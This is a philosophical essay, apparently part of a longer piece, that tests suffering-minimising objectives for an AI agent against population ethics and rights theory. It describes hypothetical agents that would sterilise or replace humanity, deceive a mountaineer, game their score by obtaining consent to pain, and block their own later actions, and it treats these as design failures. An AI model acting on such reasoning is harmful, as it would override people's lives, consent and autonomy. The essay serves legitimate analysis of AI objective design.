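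**Counting thwarted plans.** A view based on preferences can explain why a painless death is bad for someone who wants to finish raising her children or writing a book. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examines several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and finds none a satisfactory basis for a theory of benevolence. He is more hopeful about two preference-based views, although he considers neither fundamentally different from classical utilitarianism.

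However, it faces the same problem with future people, who will also have frustrated preferences. If a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, as Fehige thinks, killing everyone frustrates one generation's plans but prevents all later frustration. Giving satisfied preferences positive value would help, but the objective would no longer be purely negative and would be open to replacement arguments.

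**Häyry's theory of needs.** Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, builds a negative utilitarianism designed to survive the elimination argument. It recognises two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. Happiness doesn't count. His procedure, slightly condensed, asks the following questions about someone in a bad situation:

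1. Does the situation cause or prolong the frustration of her fundamental needs? If not, nobody has a duty to do anything.
2. Is she able to decide for herself, and does she accept the situation? If so, nobody has a duty.
3. Can she end it without involving others? If so, others have no duty.
4. Would ending it frustrate other people's fundamental needs? If not, others have a duty to help. If so, the theory defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry.

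Häyry applies this to a Big Red Button that would make humanity disappear at once. He argues that continuing to exist prolongs the frustration of humanity's needs, but that if humanity accepts this by choosing to go on, nobody has a duty to press the button. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. If everyone agreed to let the species die out, Häyry would call the decision rational, though still not a moral duty. He is less sure about other animals, but as a precaution he treats their instinct to survive as a possible form of self-direction, which counts against killing them.

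Humanity isn't a single person who can accept suffering on behalf of its members. A tortured child hasn't accepted her suffering and can't end it, so her case reaches the last question in the procedure. Because killing everyone would frustrate the needs of people who want to live, Häyry's theory defers the final judgment about her case to considerations outside the theory. It therefore doesn't imply that anyone should press the button.

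The deferral does more to block elimination than the added need does. Later generations will also have their self-direction frustrated, so an agent that added up both kinds of frustration could still prefer an empty world. Häyry's theory avoids this by not adding up conflicting needs, and he acknowledges that this introduces a side constraint.

The theory still gives answers in easier cases. In the four-person example, assuming that the three winners lose only extra pleasures, the agent has a duty to move from policy A to policy B if the fourth person objects to his suffering and can't end it himself. It has no duty to move from B to D. But Häyry adjusted the theory until it matched his own intuitions about cases like the button, so its agreement with those intuitions isn't independent evidence that it is true.

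**Valuing something besides the absence of suffering.** nathanhb concludes from the elimination argument that suffering is only a signal that something valuable is at risk. On this view, the capacity that lets a being suffer also lets it have anything worth losing, so we should promote "depth of experience" instead of minimising suffering. Depth includes memory, relationships and a sense of one's own life as a story. An empty world would score badly on this objective because it contains no depth.

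Pain can be terrible even when it signals nothing of value. A cluster headache is worth stopping even if it doesn't threaten anyone's relationships or life story. Valuing depth also doesn't answer replacement arguments. nathanhb welcomes minds that can "hold more, integrate more, experience more" than ours, and says that an AI with a much greater capacity for this would matter more than we do. If the objective is to produce as much depth as possible, killing us to make room for such minds would be justified whenever it produced more depth.

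The essay also suggests that work on shrimp welfare deserves less priority than work on existential risk. Clara Torres Latorre replied that one can deny that suffering is the only thing that matters and still think that large amounts of probable suffering in simple animals are worth preventing. nathanhb agreed that such work could have value, but maintained that other work probably does more good.

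**Prohibiting killing.** Another commenter, Raph, accused nathanhb of confusing claims about which states of the world are best with claims about what we ought to do. Someone can think an empty world is best and still deny that anyone may kill to bring it about. nathanhb admitted that conflating the two had made the case look stronger than it was, but still thought it wrong to rank an empty universe above a rich one that contains some suffering.

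Anyone who accepts the negative utilitarian criterion as Knutsson states it can't use Raph's distinction, because that criterion makes an act right whenever it leaves the least suffering. They would have to add another principle. The simplest is a ban on killing, which an agent can apply before it compares policies. The agent would discard D and E, then choose the policy with the least suffering from those that remain. The ban rules out the killing in all five of Knutsson's cases, no matter how small the risk or how happy the replacements.

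The ban has to apply to what the agent itself does. If the designer tells the agent to minimise the number of killings by anyone, it could kill everyone now to prevent the murders that later generations would commit. The designer also has to decide whether the agent may kill an attacker, or someone like Hitler, and adding up suffering can't determine where those exceptions should stop. (The case for limits of this kind comes from theories of individual rights.)

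A strict ban on killing doesn't change how the objective ranks outcomes. The agent still prefers an empty world to one that contains any suffering, and it can reach one without killing anybody by making everyone infertile. People who wanted children would suffer, as would the last generation when it grew old with nobody to look after it. But this suffering would end with them, whereas if people kept having children, suffering could continue indefinitely. To rule this out, the designer has to decide how the objective should treat births as well as deaths.

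## Checking what the objective says about creating new lives

Suppose a couple know that any child they have would be in constant pain. Most people think it would be wrong to have the child. Another couple know that their child would be very happy, but they would rather not have one, and most people think that is up to them. Together, these judgments form the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a miserable life but not wrong to decline to create a happy one, leaving aside effects on everyone except the child.

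The philosopher Jeff McMahan named the asymmetry in 1981, but Jan Narveson had already defended it. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Narveson responded to the charge that utilitarians must have as many happy children as possible. He thought a utilitarian has a duty to act only if somebody would be better or worse off as a result. He imagined a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their happiness is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will join the country. Average happiness will rise, but no Fervian will be happier. The birth of a happy child raises the average in the same way, but the child isn't happier than before, because she didn't exist before.

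By the same reasoning, being born doesn't make a miserable child less happy than before. Narveson answers that we break the duty not to inflict misery only if we have inflicted it on someone. Having a miserable child therefore breaks the duty, while a couple who decline to have a happy child haven't failed anyone.

Narveson notes that even a duty to make everyone as happy as possible wouldn't require us to have children. But parents would break that duty if their contented child could have been slightly happier, while a childless couple would keep it. Philosophers also put his argument in terms of complaints. A miserable child can complain about being born, but a child who never exists can't complain about anything. Timothy Sprigge replied that if misery gives a child a reason to complain, happiness gives her a reason to be grateful.

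McMahan himself later questioned the asymmetry in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, arguing that it relies on an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad parts of a life have value. He finds it more plausible that harming matters more than benefiting, but that view would still give us some moral reason to create happy lives. Roberts (2025) replies in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that McMahan's two most compelling arguments against the asymmetry don't quite establish what he needs.

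### A happy life with one headache

An agent that minimises suffering reaches both judgments without a special rule about births, because a miserable child adds to the sum of suffering and declining to have a happy child adds nothing. The objective runs into trouble when the happy child would also suffer a little, as in Hurka's case of the happy billions and the toothache. If she would have 80,000 units of happiness and a single headache, which counts as 1 unit of suffering, a strict minimiser must not create her. Since nearly everyone has at least one headache, the same reasoning counts against almost every birth.

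| Objective | Miserable child | Happy child, no suffering | Happy child, one headache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional utilitarianism | Don't create | Create | Create |
| Weak negative, *w* = 2 | Don't create | Create | Create |
| Lexical threshold | Don't create | Create | Create |
| Lexical | Don't create | Create | Don't create |
| Strong negative | Don't create | Either | Don't create |
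| Procreation asymmetry | Don't create | Either | Either |

If we read the asymmetry as leaving people free to choose whether to have happy children, none of the five objectives matches the last row. An objective that counts happiness requires the agent to create the untroubled child, and one that ignores happiness forbids creating the child with the headache.

*The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics* (Vetter, 1969) accepted that, considering only the child's utility, it is better to have no children, but still recommended having them once the parents' utility is counted too. A strict minimiser can likewise approve of a birth that prevents enough suffering for other people. If a child would suffer 50 units over her lifetime, the minimiser must favour the birth if the couple would suffer 60 units of grief without her, and oppose it if they would suffer 40. In neither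 case does the objective leave the couple free to choose, although that freedom was half of the original intuition.

### Fehige on satisfied preferences

The same problem arises for someone who minimises frustrated preferences. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) uses the name antifrustrationism for his view that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. Suppose an advertisement makes a man want a gold watch, and the company then gives him one. He seems no better off than if he had never wanted a watch. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li describes a similar judgment about self-interest, that nobody has a reason to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied.

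On Fehige's view, we should satisfy the preferences people have, but we do no good by creating people whose preferences will be satisfied. A simple way to apply this to populations is to count frustrated preferences and treat them all as equally strong.

| Population | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated | Antifrustrationist score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
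| Ten people who each get all 100 things they want | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ten people who each get 99 of the 100 | 990 | 10 | 980 | −10 |
| One person who gets 1 of the 10 things he wants | 1 | 9 | −8 | −9 |

The ten fully satisfied people score the same as having no people at all. If each of them has one unmet preference, they score worse than having no people, and also worse than a single person who gets almost nothing he wants and has nine unmet preferences. Weighting preferences by strength helps if his are for food and shelter and theirs are for better weather. But even if each of his unmet preferences counted a hundred times as much as one of theirs, 901 people with one trivial disappointment each would still score worse than he does.

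The watch is also a favourable example for Fehige. Someone who comes to love music acquires new preferences too, and most people would say her life is better for it. A defender can answer that music satisfied her existing wish for an interesting life. That may be true, but then we can't use existing people's experience to test what satisfied preferences are worth to someone who would otherwise never exist.

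### Worlds that each side finds hard to accept

Traditional utilitarianism has its own difficulty with population size. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that a utilitarian who adds up well-being must accept what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

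A life can be barely worth living either because it contains almost nothing good or bad, or because its suffering nearly cancels its happiness. Suffering minimisers treat these two cases very differently.

| World | Net total | Total at *w* = 2 | Suffering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty: nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flourishing: 10 billion people, each with 101 units of happiness and 1 of suffering | 1 trillion | 990 billion | 10 billion |
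| Drab: 2 trillion people, each with 1 unit of happiness and no suffering | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 0 |
| Rough: 2 trillion people, each with 51 units of happiness and 50 of suffering | 2 trillion | −98 trillion | 100 trillion |

The traditional utilitarian prefers both the drab world and the rough one to the flourishing one. An agent that doubles the weight on suffering rejects the rough world but still prefers the drab one to the flourishing one. The strict minimiser also rejects the rough world, but it ranks the drab and empty worlds equal first, above the flourishing one, because ten billion people in the flourishing world each have a headache. So it only partly escapes Parfit's problem, and it has to prefer an empty world to a flourishing one with slight suffering.

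People who object to the repugnant conclusion may be failing to grasp how many people two trillion is. Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö both accept the conclusion. Difficulty grasping large numbers is a weaker explanation for objections to preferring the empty world, because that preference already appears with one very happy person and one headache. But suffering minimisers find the empty world less troubling than their critics do, because it contains nobody who misses the happiness.

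Magnus Vinding thinks the repugnant conclusion is the wrong test because it needn't involve any trade between happiness and suffering. The "very repugnant conclusion" does involve such a trade. Suppose we add ten billion people in torment, at −100 each, to a drab world of 3 trillion people. The total falls to 2 trillion, still twice that of the flourishing world. Even at *w* = 2, this enlarged world comes out slightly ahead, at 1 trillion. A lexical threshold rules it out if the torment is past that threshold.

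Strict minimisers face an opposite case, "near-perfect paradise vs. small hell", which *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023) discusses. The hell contains ten people who suffer 1,000 units each, for a total of 10,000. The paradise contains 20,000 people who each have one headache, which counts as one unit, for a total of 20,000, so the strict minimiser chooses the hell. A threshold view avoids this result, as it does in Gustafsson's case of torture and pinpricks.

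The procreation asymmetry holds that miserable lives count against creating people, while happy lives don't count in favour. Accepting it can lead even people who don't aim to minimise suffering to favour an empty world. Nils Holtug imagines that the last people on Earth could repopulate it with billions of people, nearly all of them happy but a few inevitably miserable. If the asymmetry is right, they should let humanity end.

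Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that "neither better nor worse" can't mean "exactly as good" here. If a slightly good life and an excellent one were each exactly as good as no life, they would be as good as each other, which they aren't. So happy lives must be harder to compare with no life than they would be if their value were simply zero, and adding them to something bad need not make the whole worse. A philosopher can reasonably give this answer, but a designer whose objective gives every world a single number can't, since any two numbers can be compared.

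Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives happiness a different role, in which the happiness in a possible life can permit us to create it but can't require us to. The suffering in that life can still require us not to create it. This view fits the last row of the table of objectives, because the headache no longer rules out the birth. An agent couldn't implement it just by adding up happiness and suffering, since it has to keep reasons that permit separate from reasons that require.

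### MacAskill's case for happy lives

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill rejects the asymmetry and argues that creating happy people makes the world better. He thinks any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good argument that it is good to create a flourishing one. He also imagines happy children going on to live rewarding lives, and finds it intuitive that the world is at least a little better because they exist.

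Vinding's critique points to several arguments that support only the first claim. One is Fehige's, which holds that a frustrated preference is bad for someone but the absence of a preference isn't. MacAskill's "any argument" is therefore too strong, though Fehige's argument may still be wrong. Vinding also notes that the children in the example already exist. Someone who sees no value in creating new people can still want these children's happiness to continue, because the children would lose something if it stopped. To avoid this ambiguity, we could ask whether an uninhabited planet would be better if happy children came into existence there. Many people would probably still say yes, but that is the intuition that defenders of the asymmetry reject.

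MacAskill also appeals to work by Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves on how to act when one is unsure which theory of population ethics is right. They found that a new life counts as a benefit if its well-being is above a low positive level. Vinding objects that their analysis seems to leave out asymmetric theories. Including those theories should raise the level, by an amount that depends on how likely we think they are. MacAskill does accept one asymmetry, arguing that the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good.

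Surveys give neither side much support. MacAskill cites the roughly symmetrical ratings that Caviola and colleagues found for adding a happy or an unhappy person. In a pilot study by the same team, 101 people instead judged the use of a machine that creates a person at the push of a button. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), creating a happy person averaged 4.4 and an unhappy one 1.4. One of the researchers attributes this apparently strong support for the asymmetry mostly to the machine and the button.

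### Counting pleasure only for people who exist

One could try to save the asymmetry by counting happiness in existing people's lives but not as a reason to create anyone. David Benatar defends such a view in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He counts both pleasure and pain when comparing two lives a person could lead, but when comparing a life with never existing, he counts the pain against the life without counting the pleasure in its favour. He concludes that coming into existence harms everyone whose life contains any pain, even if the life is very good.

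Lohmar (2026), in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, asks what could explain this difference. We might judge non-existence by the interests of the person who actually exists, or by those a possible person would have. Each version that makes sense treats pain and pleasure alike, because anyone with an interest in avoiding pain also has an interest in pleasure. Lohmar thinks Benatar would have to call the difference a brute fact.

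He then develops an objection by Campbell Brown. Life A has a tiny pleasure and no pain, while life B has enormous pleasure and a tiny pain. On Benatar's view, non-existence is better than B because of the pain, and B is better than A because it has far more pleasure. Non-existence should therefore be better than A, yet Benatar's view makes them equally good, since A contains no pain. Lohmar adds that something better than a very good life should itself be good, but non-existence isn't good even on Benatar's view.

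Lohmar's own "chain reaction" argument concerns births that happen one after another. Suppose each child brings her parent 3 units of pleasure and has 1 unit of pain in her own life. When the parent already exists, the birth scores 3 − 1 = 2, so it is good. Once the child exists, her pleasures count too, so it is good for her to have a child, and so on for a million births. But if we judge all million births at the start, only the first parent's pleasure counts. The series then scores 3 − 1,000,000 = −999,997, which is terrible, even though each birth is good when it happens.

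This would be a serious fault in an automated agent. At the start, its objective would favour exactly one birth, but after that birth it would favour another. The agent would therefore have a reason to stop its later self from acting on the objective.

A strict minimiser doesn't have this problem, because it ignores the parents' pleasure too. It scores each birth at −1 and a million births at −1,000,000. It also ranks the three options consistently, with life A and non-existence tied above life B. So Lohmar's arguments count against treating happiness differently depending on who exists, but not against the strict view. He concludes that anyone who wants the asymmetry should base it on our duties, such as a stronger duty to avoid harm than to benefit, instead of on what is better or worse for a person.

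### Theories that forbid only harm

Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, prove that this alternative has serious problems of its own. They study theories that share a principle they call Harmless Permission: an act that affects only who exists and how well off they are is permissible if it results in neither comparative nor existential harm. They set aside choices between creating different people. An act results in *comparative harm* to someone if she would exist and be better off under an available alternative. It results in *existential harm* to her if her life is bad overall and she wouldn't exist under an alternative.

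This explains the asymmetry well. A miserable child suffers existential harm, and a child who never exists can't suffer any. The simplest such theory tells us to minimise total harm, comparing each person's position with the best available for her. Campbell and Kaczmarek test it on a case from Jacob Ross:

| Option | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Doesn't exist | 9 |
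| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Minimising harm requires option 1, and this illustrates two problems that a better theory has to solve:

- **Improvable life avoidance.** The agent must not create Bob with a good life, because his life could have been better. But the only way to improve it is to make Anne miserable, and Bob would hardly thank us for avoiding his complaint by leaving him out of existence.
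- **Requiring a dominated option.** Option 2 is better than option 1 for Anne and worse for nobody, and the theory still forbids it.

Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have each proposed a theory that solves both problems by judging an option on whether anyone could reasonably object to it. McDermott allows a person to object only if some alternative is better for her and results in less total harm. Bob can't object to option 2, since option 3 results in more total harm. McDermott's theory therefore permits option 2, and Horton's requires it.

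Both theories fail in another case, which Campbell and Kaczmarek then extend to any number of people. Here it is with a million:

| Option | Ella | Each of a million others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −9 | Doesn't exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

They ask a harm-avoidance theory to respect four principles, given here in simpler words:

- **Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition:** it is wrong to choose an option with only bad lives if another would give those people good lives and add others who are equally well off.
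- **Less-Improvable Life Acceptance:** suppose an act harms at most one person, and the alternative is even worse for her. If the alternative isn't required when these are the only two options, adding a third doesn't make it required.
- **Limit Permissible Harm:** an act is wrong if it harms vastly more people than the alternatives do, and harms each of them vastly more.
- **No Dilemmas:** at least one option is permissible.

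The contradiction then takes five steps:

1. If only options 1 and 3 are available, option 1 harms nobody. Ella would be worse off under option 3, and the others don't exist. By Harmless Permission, option 1 is permissible, so option 3 isn't required.
2. By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, adding option 2 doesn't make option 3 required.
3. Since at least one option is permissible and option 3 isn't the only one, option 1 or option 2 must be permissible.
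4. Option 1 isn't, because Ella is miserable and option 2 would give everyone a good life.
5. Option 2 isn't, because it leaves each of a million people 999 units worse off than option 3 would. (If these numbers are too small to break the limit, we can raise them.)

So anyone who keeps Harmless Permission has to give up one of the four principles. Campbell and Kaczmarek think calling the case a dilemma is the least promising response, since the case doesn't feel impossible to resolve. Allowing option 1 would mean allowing a world of pure misery when everyone could have a good life.

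One could reject Less-Improvable Life Acceptance by saying that the others' happiness excuses the harm to Ella in option 3, while nothing excuses it in option 1. But suppose Georgia would be equally well off, at 100, whether or not we create Irving with an excellent life, and that a third option would raise her to 101 but create Hank in agony. The same reasoning would then require us to create Irving, because his happiness excuses Georgia's missing unit. That contradicts the asymmetry the theory was meant to explain. An earlier paper, *The parent trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025), finds a similar fault in theories that make an act's rightness depend on whether the agent performs it. On those theories too, the presence of wrong options can create a duty to have happy children, even if this makes the parent worse off.

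Limit Permissible Harm looks like the easiest principle to give up, and Campbell and Kaczmarek allow that rejecting it may be less damaging than rejecting one of the others. As they state it, the limits can depend on the options available, so one could always set them just above the harm an act does, and no act would ever violate the principle. Their proof needs the stronger claim that the limits are fixed in advance. One way to deny that claim is to give people who will exist anyway absolute priority over well-off people whose existence depends on the choice. This would require option 2, but it would also, unattractively, require an agent to give Josie a life at 101 and any number of new people lives at 1, when it could have given everyone 99.

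They extend the challenge to the asymmetry itself. If we have no duty to create happy people, it is hard to see how we could have a duty to make Ella worse off to create them, and step 1 says only that we have no such duty. This part is an argument from plausibility, not a proof, but a defender of the asymmetry would need a good reason to resist it. A traditional utilitarian avoids the contradiction by rejecting step 1, because she thinks the million happy lives are worth Ella's extra unit of misery.

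A strict suffering minimiser can't satisfy all four principles either. Suppose lives above zero contain only happiness and lives below zero contain only suffering. Options 1, 2 and 3 then contain 9, 0 and 10 units of suffering, so the agent chooses option 2 however many people lose 999 units of happiness. This violates Limit Permissible Harm. If each of the million others also has one headache, options 2 and 3 each contain at least a million units of suffering. The agent then chooses option 1 and leaves Ella miserable, although everyone could have had a good life.

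## Checking the objective against individual rights

A ban on killing is a side constraint, a limit that holds even when breaking it would lead to a better overall outcome. The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a political theory on such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Like a suffering minimiser, he held that one person's pleasure cannot justify another's pain.

Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more pleasure from every resource than anyone else. Suppose an apple would give the monster 100 units of pleasure or spare a hungry person 1 unit of suffering. A traditional utilitarian gives the monster every apple, and so does an agent with *w* = 2, because the hunger then counts for only 2. A strict minimiser gives the apple to the hungry person. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes a more practical version, in which the resources that keep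 a hundred humans happy could instead support a million new beings who are ten times happier. An agent that maximises well-being might replace the humans, but the extra happiness gives a strict minimiser no reason to do so.

A suffering minimiser is more vulnerable to a utility monster that suffers than to one that feels pleasure. If going without an apple causes this being 100 units of suffering and anyone else 1, the minimiser gives it all the apples while everyone else goes hungry. For Nozick, who should get the apples depends first on who owns them.

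### Hurting one person to spare five

Suppose five patients each face 2 units of pain from an illness. A doctor can prevent this only by taking bone marrow from a healthy woman, who would suffer 5 units and refuses. A suffering minimiser would force her, because that lowers the total from 10 to 5, but a side constraint against assault would forbid it.

A penalty for harm leads to the same decision as the constraint only when there are few patients. Compared with doing nothing, forcing the woman produces a net gain of 5 and a harm of 5, so an agent with harm aversion λ won't force her if λ is above 1. With ten patients the net gain is 15, and the agent holds back only if λ is above 3. For any value of λ, enough patients will outweigh her refusal.

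Nozick also distinguished respecting rights from minimising violations of them. An agent with the second aim, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", will violate one person's rights to stop someone else from violating several people's. The table compares both kinds of agent with the suffering minimiser.

| Case | Suffering minimiser | Minimiser of rights violations | Agent under a side constraint |
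| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force the woman to give marrow, sparing five patients 2 units each | Does it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hurt her just as much to stop an attacker from inflicting 2 units on each of five people | Does it | Does it | Refuses |
| Secretly film someone who never finds out, with no effect on anyone's suffering | Indifferent | Refuses | Refuses |

The second row looks paradoxical because, if assault is so bad, it seems odd to forbid one assault that would prevent five. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) says the most popular answer is that the constraint is agent-relative, which means that it applies to each agent's own conduct and doesn't require anyone to reduce the number of assaults in the world. He also cites the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's reply that someone who doesn't even prefer a world with fewer killings of innocent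 people hardly seems to think such killings matter. A rights theorist can prefer that world and still deny that her preference permits her to kill, but she then needs to explain why she may not act on it.

### Separate lives

Someone may go to the dentist because a little pain now prevents more later. Nozick argues that this reasoning doesn't justify making one person suffer whenever others would gain more, because society isn't a larger being that gains from its own sacrifice. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives", he writes. The woman who gives the marrow doesn't feel the patients' relief, so it can't justify her sacrifice in the way that preventing later pain justifies a trip to the dentist.

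The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that this argument is too easy, because a utilitarian needn't believe in a social being. She can start from the principle that it is rational to minimise costs, whoever bears them, and treat a trip to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is affected. A suffering minimiser can say the same. To resist this, Nozick has to claim that the patient's reason to accept the pain is that it spares *her* something worse. That is plausible, but close to what the argument was meant to prove.

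Nozick writes that there is "no justified sacrifice of some of us for others". Even if we grant this, it may not follow that imposing a sacrifice wrongs the person who bears it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the claim could mean only that nobody has to make sacrifices for others and that a better total doesn't justify imposing them. Nozick gets the prohibition on imposing sacrifices by adding that we must respect each person as someone with ends of her own. The fact that people are separate therefore can't support the prohibition without this requirement of respect.

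It is also unclear how strong the constraint should be. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Our separateness may give each of us some protection against being used for others without making that protection absolute. Nozick left open whether constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. Under moderate theories they may, so it is impermissible to kill one person to save another but perhaps permissible to kill one to save a million.

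The strength of the constraint matters to the council choosing between the lake and the nurses. Nozick's basic rights are negative, meaning they forbid others to do certain things to us but don't entitle us to help. The thirty dying patients therefore have no right to nursing, and Nozick would not let a state tax their neighbours to fund it. One can reject this and still forbid the doctor from taking the woman's bone marrow by force, since taxing some of a person's income is a much smaller intrusion. But a designer who includes constraints must decide which rights they protect, and a long list of rights could rule out most ways of relieving suffering.

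### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is wrong to kill one person and use his organs to save three, but permissible to leave one person to drown to save three others. D'Alessandro uses these cases to illustrate the claim that reasons against causing a harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it. One person dies and three live in both cases, so a rule that scores only outcomes ranks them equally unless they differ in some further result, such as how much people come to fear hospitals.

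A strict suffering minimiser has no reason to save lives as such, which makes the transplant case an awkward test for it. It would kill the donor if the three patients would otherwise die in pain that no drug could control. If it could sedate them, it would probably let them die and leave the donor alone, but only because this avoids suffering. It would give no weight in itself to the donor's life or the patients' lives.

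But the distinction between doing and allowing can't justify every refusal to help. If the woman could spare the five patients by pressing a call button, almost nobody would excuse her for not pressing it. A defender of constraints can accept a strong duty to relieve suffering by permissible means and deny only that this duty extends to forcing someone else to suffer.

### Whether suffering adds up across people

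The minimiser's case for taking the marrow relies on the number 10, which is a sum over five people. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denied that such sums matter. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) retells his best-known case, in which David needs a whole dose of a drug to survive and five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance, because none of the six stands to lose more than one life.

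He says the same about pain, writing that many people's minor headaches do not "add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". That is true, but a suffering minimiser need only claim that two people being in pain is worse than one. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) allows that a loss may be no larger because more people suffer it, but questions why the additional people's losses should count for nothing.

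Taurek has another argument, which Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restates roughly as follows:

1. If Y could save either X's life or his own arm, he wouldn't be obliged to give up the arm.
2. No difference between Y and us could oblige us to save X's life when Y isn't obliged to.
3. So it can't be true that we ought to save X's life rather than Y's arm.

The natural reply is that Y would lose an arm if X were saved, while we would lose nothing. Taurek rejects this reply, but it seems right. If a nurse has one dose of painkiller, she should give it to the patient in agony before the patient with a mild ache, as Parfit also thinks. The second patient might be free to keep a dose of his own because he would otherwise have to give it up, but the nurse gives up nothing.

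A coin toss is also difficult to write as an objective. Suppose an agent can help David, one of the five, or all five. On Taurek's view, helping David is neither better nor worse than either alternative. Yet helping all five is surely better than helping only one of them. If we gave each option a number, the number for helping David would have to equal the other two, but those two would have to differ.

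Henning distinguishes this position from T. M. Scanlon's. Taurek and Nozick deny that benefits to several people add up to a greater overall good. Scanlon seems to allow that they do in some sense, but denies that we must always produce that good. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Objections must come from individuals, so people with small complaints can't pool them against someone with a large one. The woman's objection to 5 units of pain is stronger than any one patient's objection to 2, which counts against forcing her.

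In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Electrical equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him now means cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

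A strict minimiser ignores the viewers' pleasure but has to count their annoyance. If Jones would suffer 1,000 units and each of a hundred million viewers would suffer 0.001 units from the interruption, the viewers' total is 100,000 units, so the minimiser leaves him there. A minimiser who gives lexical priority to suffering above a threshold would free him if his pain exceeded it. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, jokes that some Harvard philosophers might free him immediately, and doubts that most people would agree with them. Even so, it is hard to imagine a viewer justifying the delay to Jones in person.

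Scanlon does let numbers matter when the harms are equal. If an agent can save one person or two from the same injury, a principle that ignores the second of the two gives her a complaint, because her presence makes no difference to the decision. Tom Regan reaches a similar position in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), using two principles for cases in which an agent can't avoid overriding somebody's rights:

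- **Comparable harms:** if each individual faces a comparable harm, override the rights of the few instead of the many.
- **Unequal harms:** if one individual would end up worse off than any of the others would, spare that individual, however many others there are.

In Regan's lifeboat case, four humans and a dog will all drown unless one goes overboard. Regan would sacrifice the dog because he thinks death harms a dog less than a human, and he would sacrifice a million dogs for the same reason. Someone who strictly minimised suffering would compare only the terror, pain and grief that each death causes. If the dog would suffer more while drowning and nobody would miss one of the humans, they would sacrifice that human.

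Regan's principles need a boundary between harms that are comparable and harms that aren't. If 8 and 9 units of pain are comparable, the number of people harmed determines which pain to prevent. If they aren't, a million people must suffer 8 so that one person doesn't suffer 9. A chain of small steps between harms makes this boundary hard to place, as it does for a lexical threshold. Scanlon's view has the same difficulty when harms are close but unequal.

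### Consent and painless wrongs

If the woman in the marrow case agrees to donate, the conflict disappears, because a rights holder can waive her right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of boxers, who each agree to let the other hit them. With her consent, the constraint no longer forbids the operation, which still lowers the total from 10 to 5.

A suffering minimiser can also override the consent of the person it is trying to help. A mountaineer may accept cold, fear and exhaustion to reach a summit she has wanted to climb for years. A strict minimiser counts this suffering but gives no weight to her reaching the summit, so it has to stop her unless staying at home would make her suffer more. It could also have a reason to deceive her, because closing the mountain without telling her why might spare her some frustration.

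One remedy is to count only involuntary suffering. Braus calls suffering "unnecessary" if it is real and involuntary, if we can reduce it, and if the attempt is unlikely to cause more misery than it prevents. He applies this to Jehovah's Witnesses, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. An adult who refuses a transfusion for herself has chosen the consequences, so her doctor may not force one on her. Her young child hasn't made that choice, so the doctor must treat the child even if the mother objects.

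Counting only involuntary suffering seems right in both cases, but it gives an agent a new way to improve its score, which is to get people to agree to their pain. A hospital could ask every patient to sign a form accepting long waits, and the pain in the waiting room would no longer count. The designer therefore has to say when consent is valid, including how much the person must understand and what pressure others may put on her, and can't work this out from the amount of pain.

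Braus also thinks doctors are often required to stop a suicide attempt by force. This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the Witness, who may also die by her own choice. He could point out that many people who attempt suicide aren't in a state to decide, but he says we should settle such cases by asking which action leads to the least avoidable misery. If we use that test to decide when a choice counts, autonomy protects people only when respecting it is likely to reduce suffering.

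Some wrongs cause no suffering, as when a landlord films a tenant with a hidden camera and she never finds out. An agent that only minimises suffering would have no reason to object to the filming, and would have a reason to support it if it prevented any suffering.

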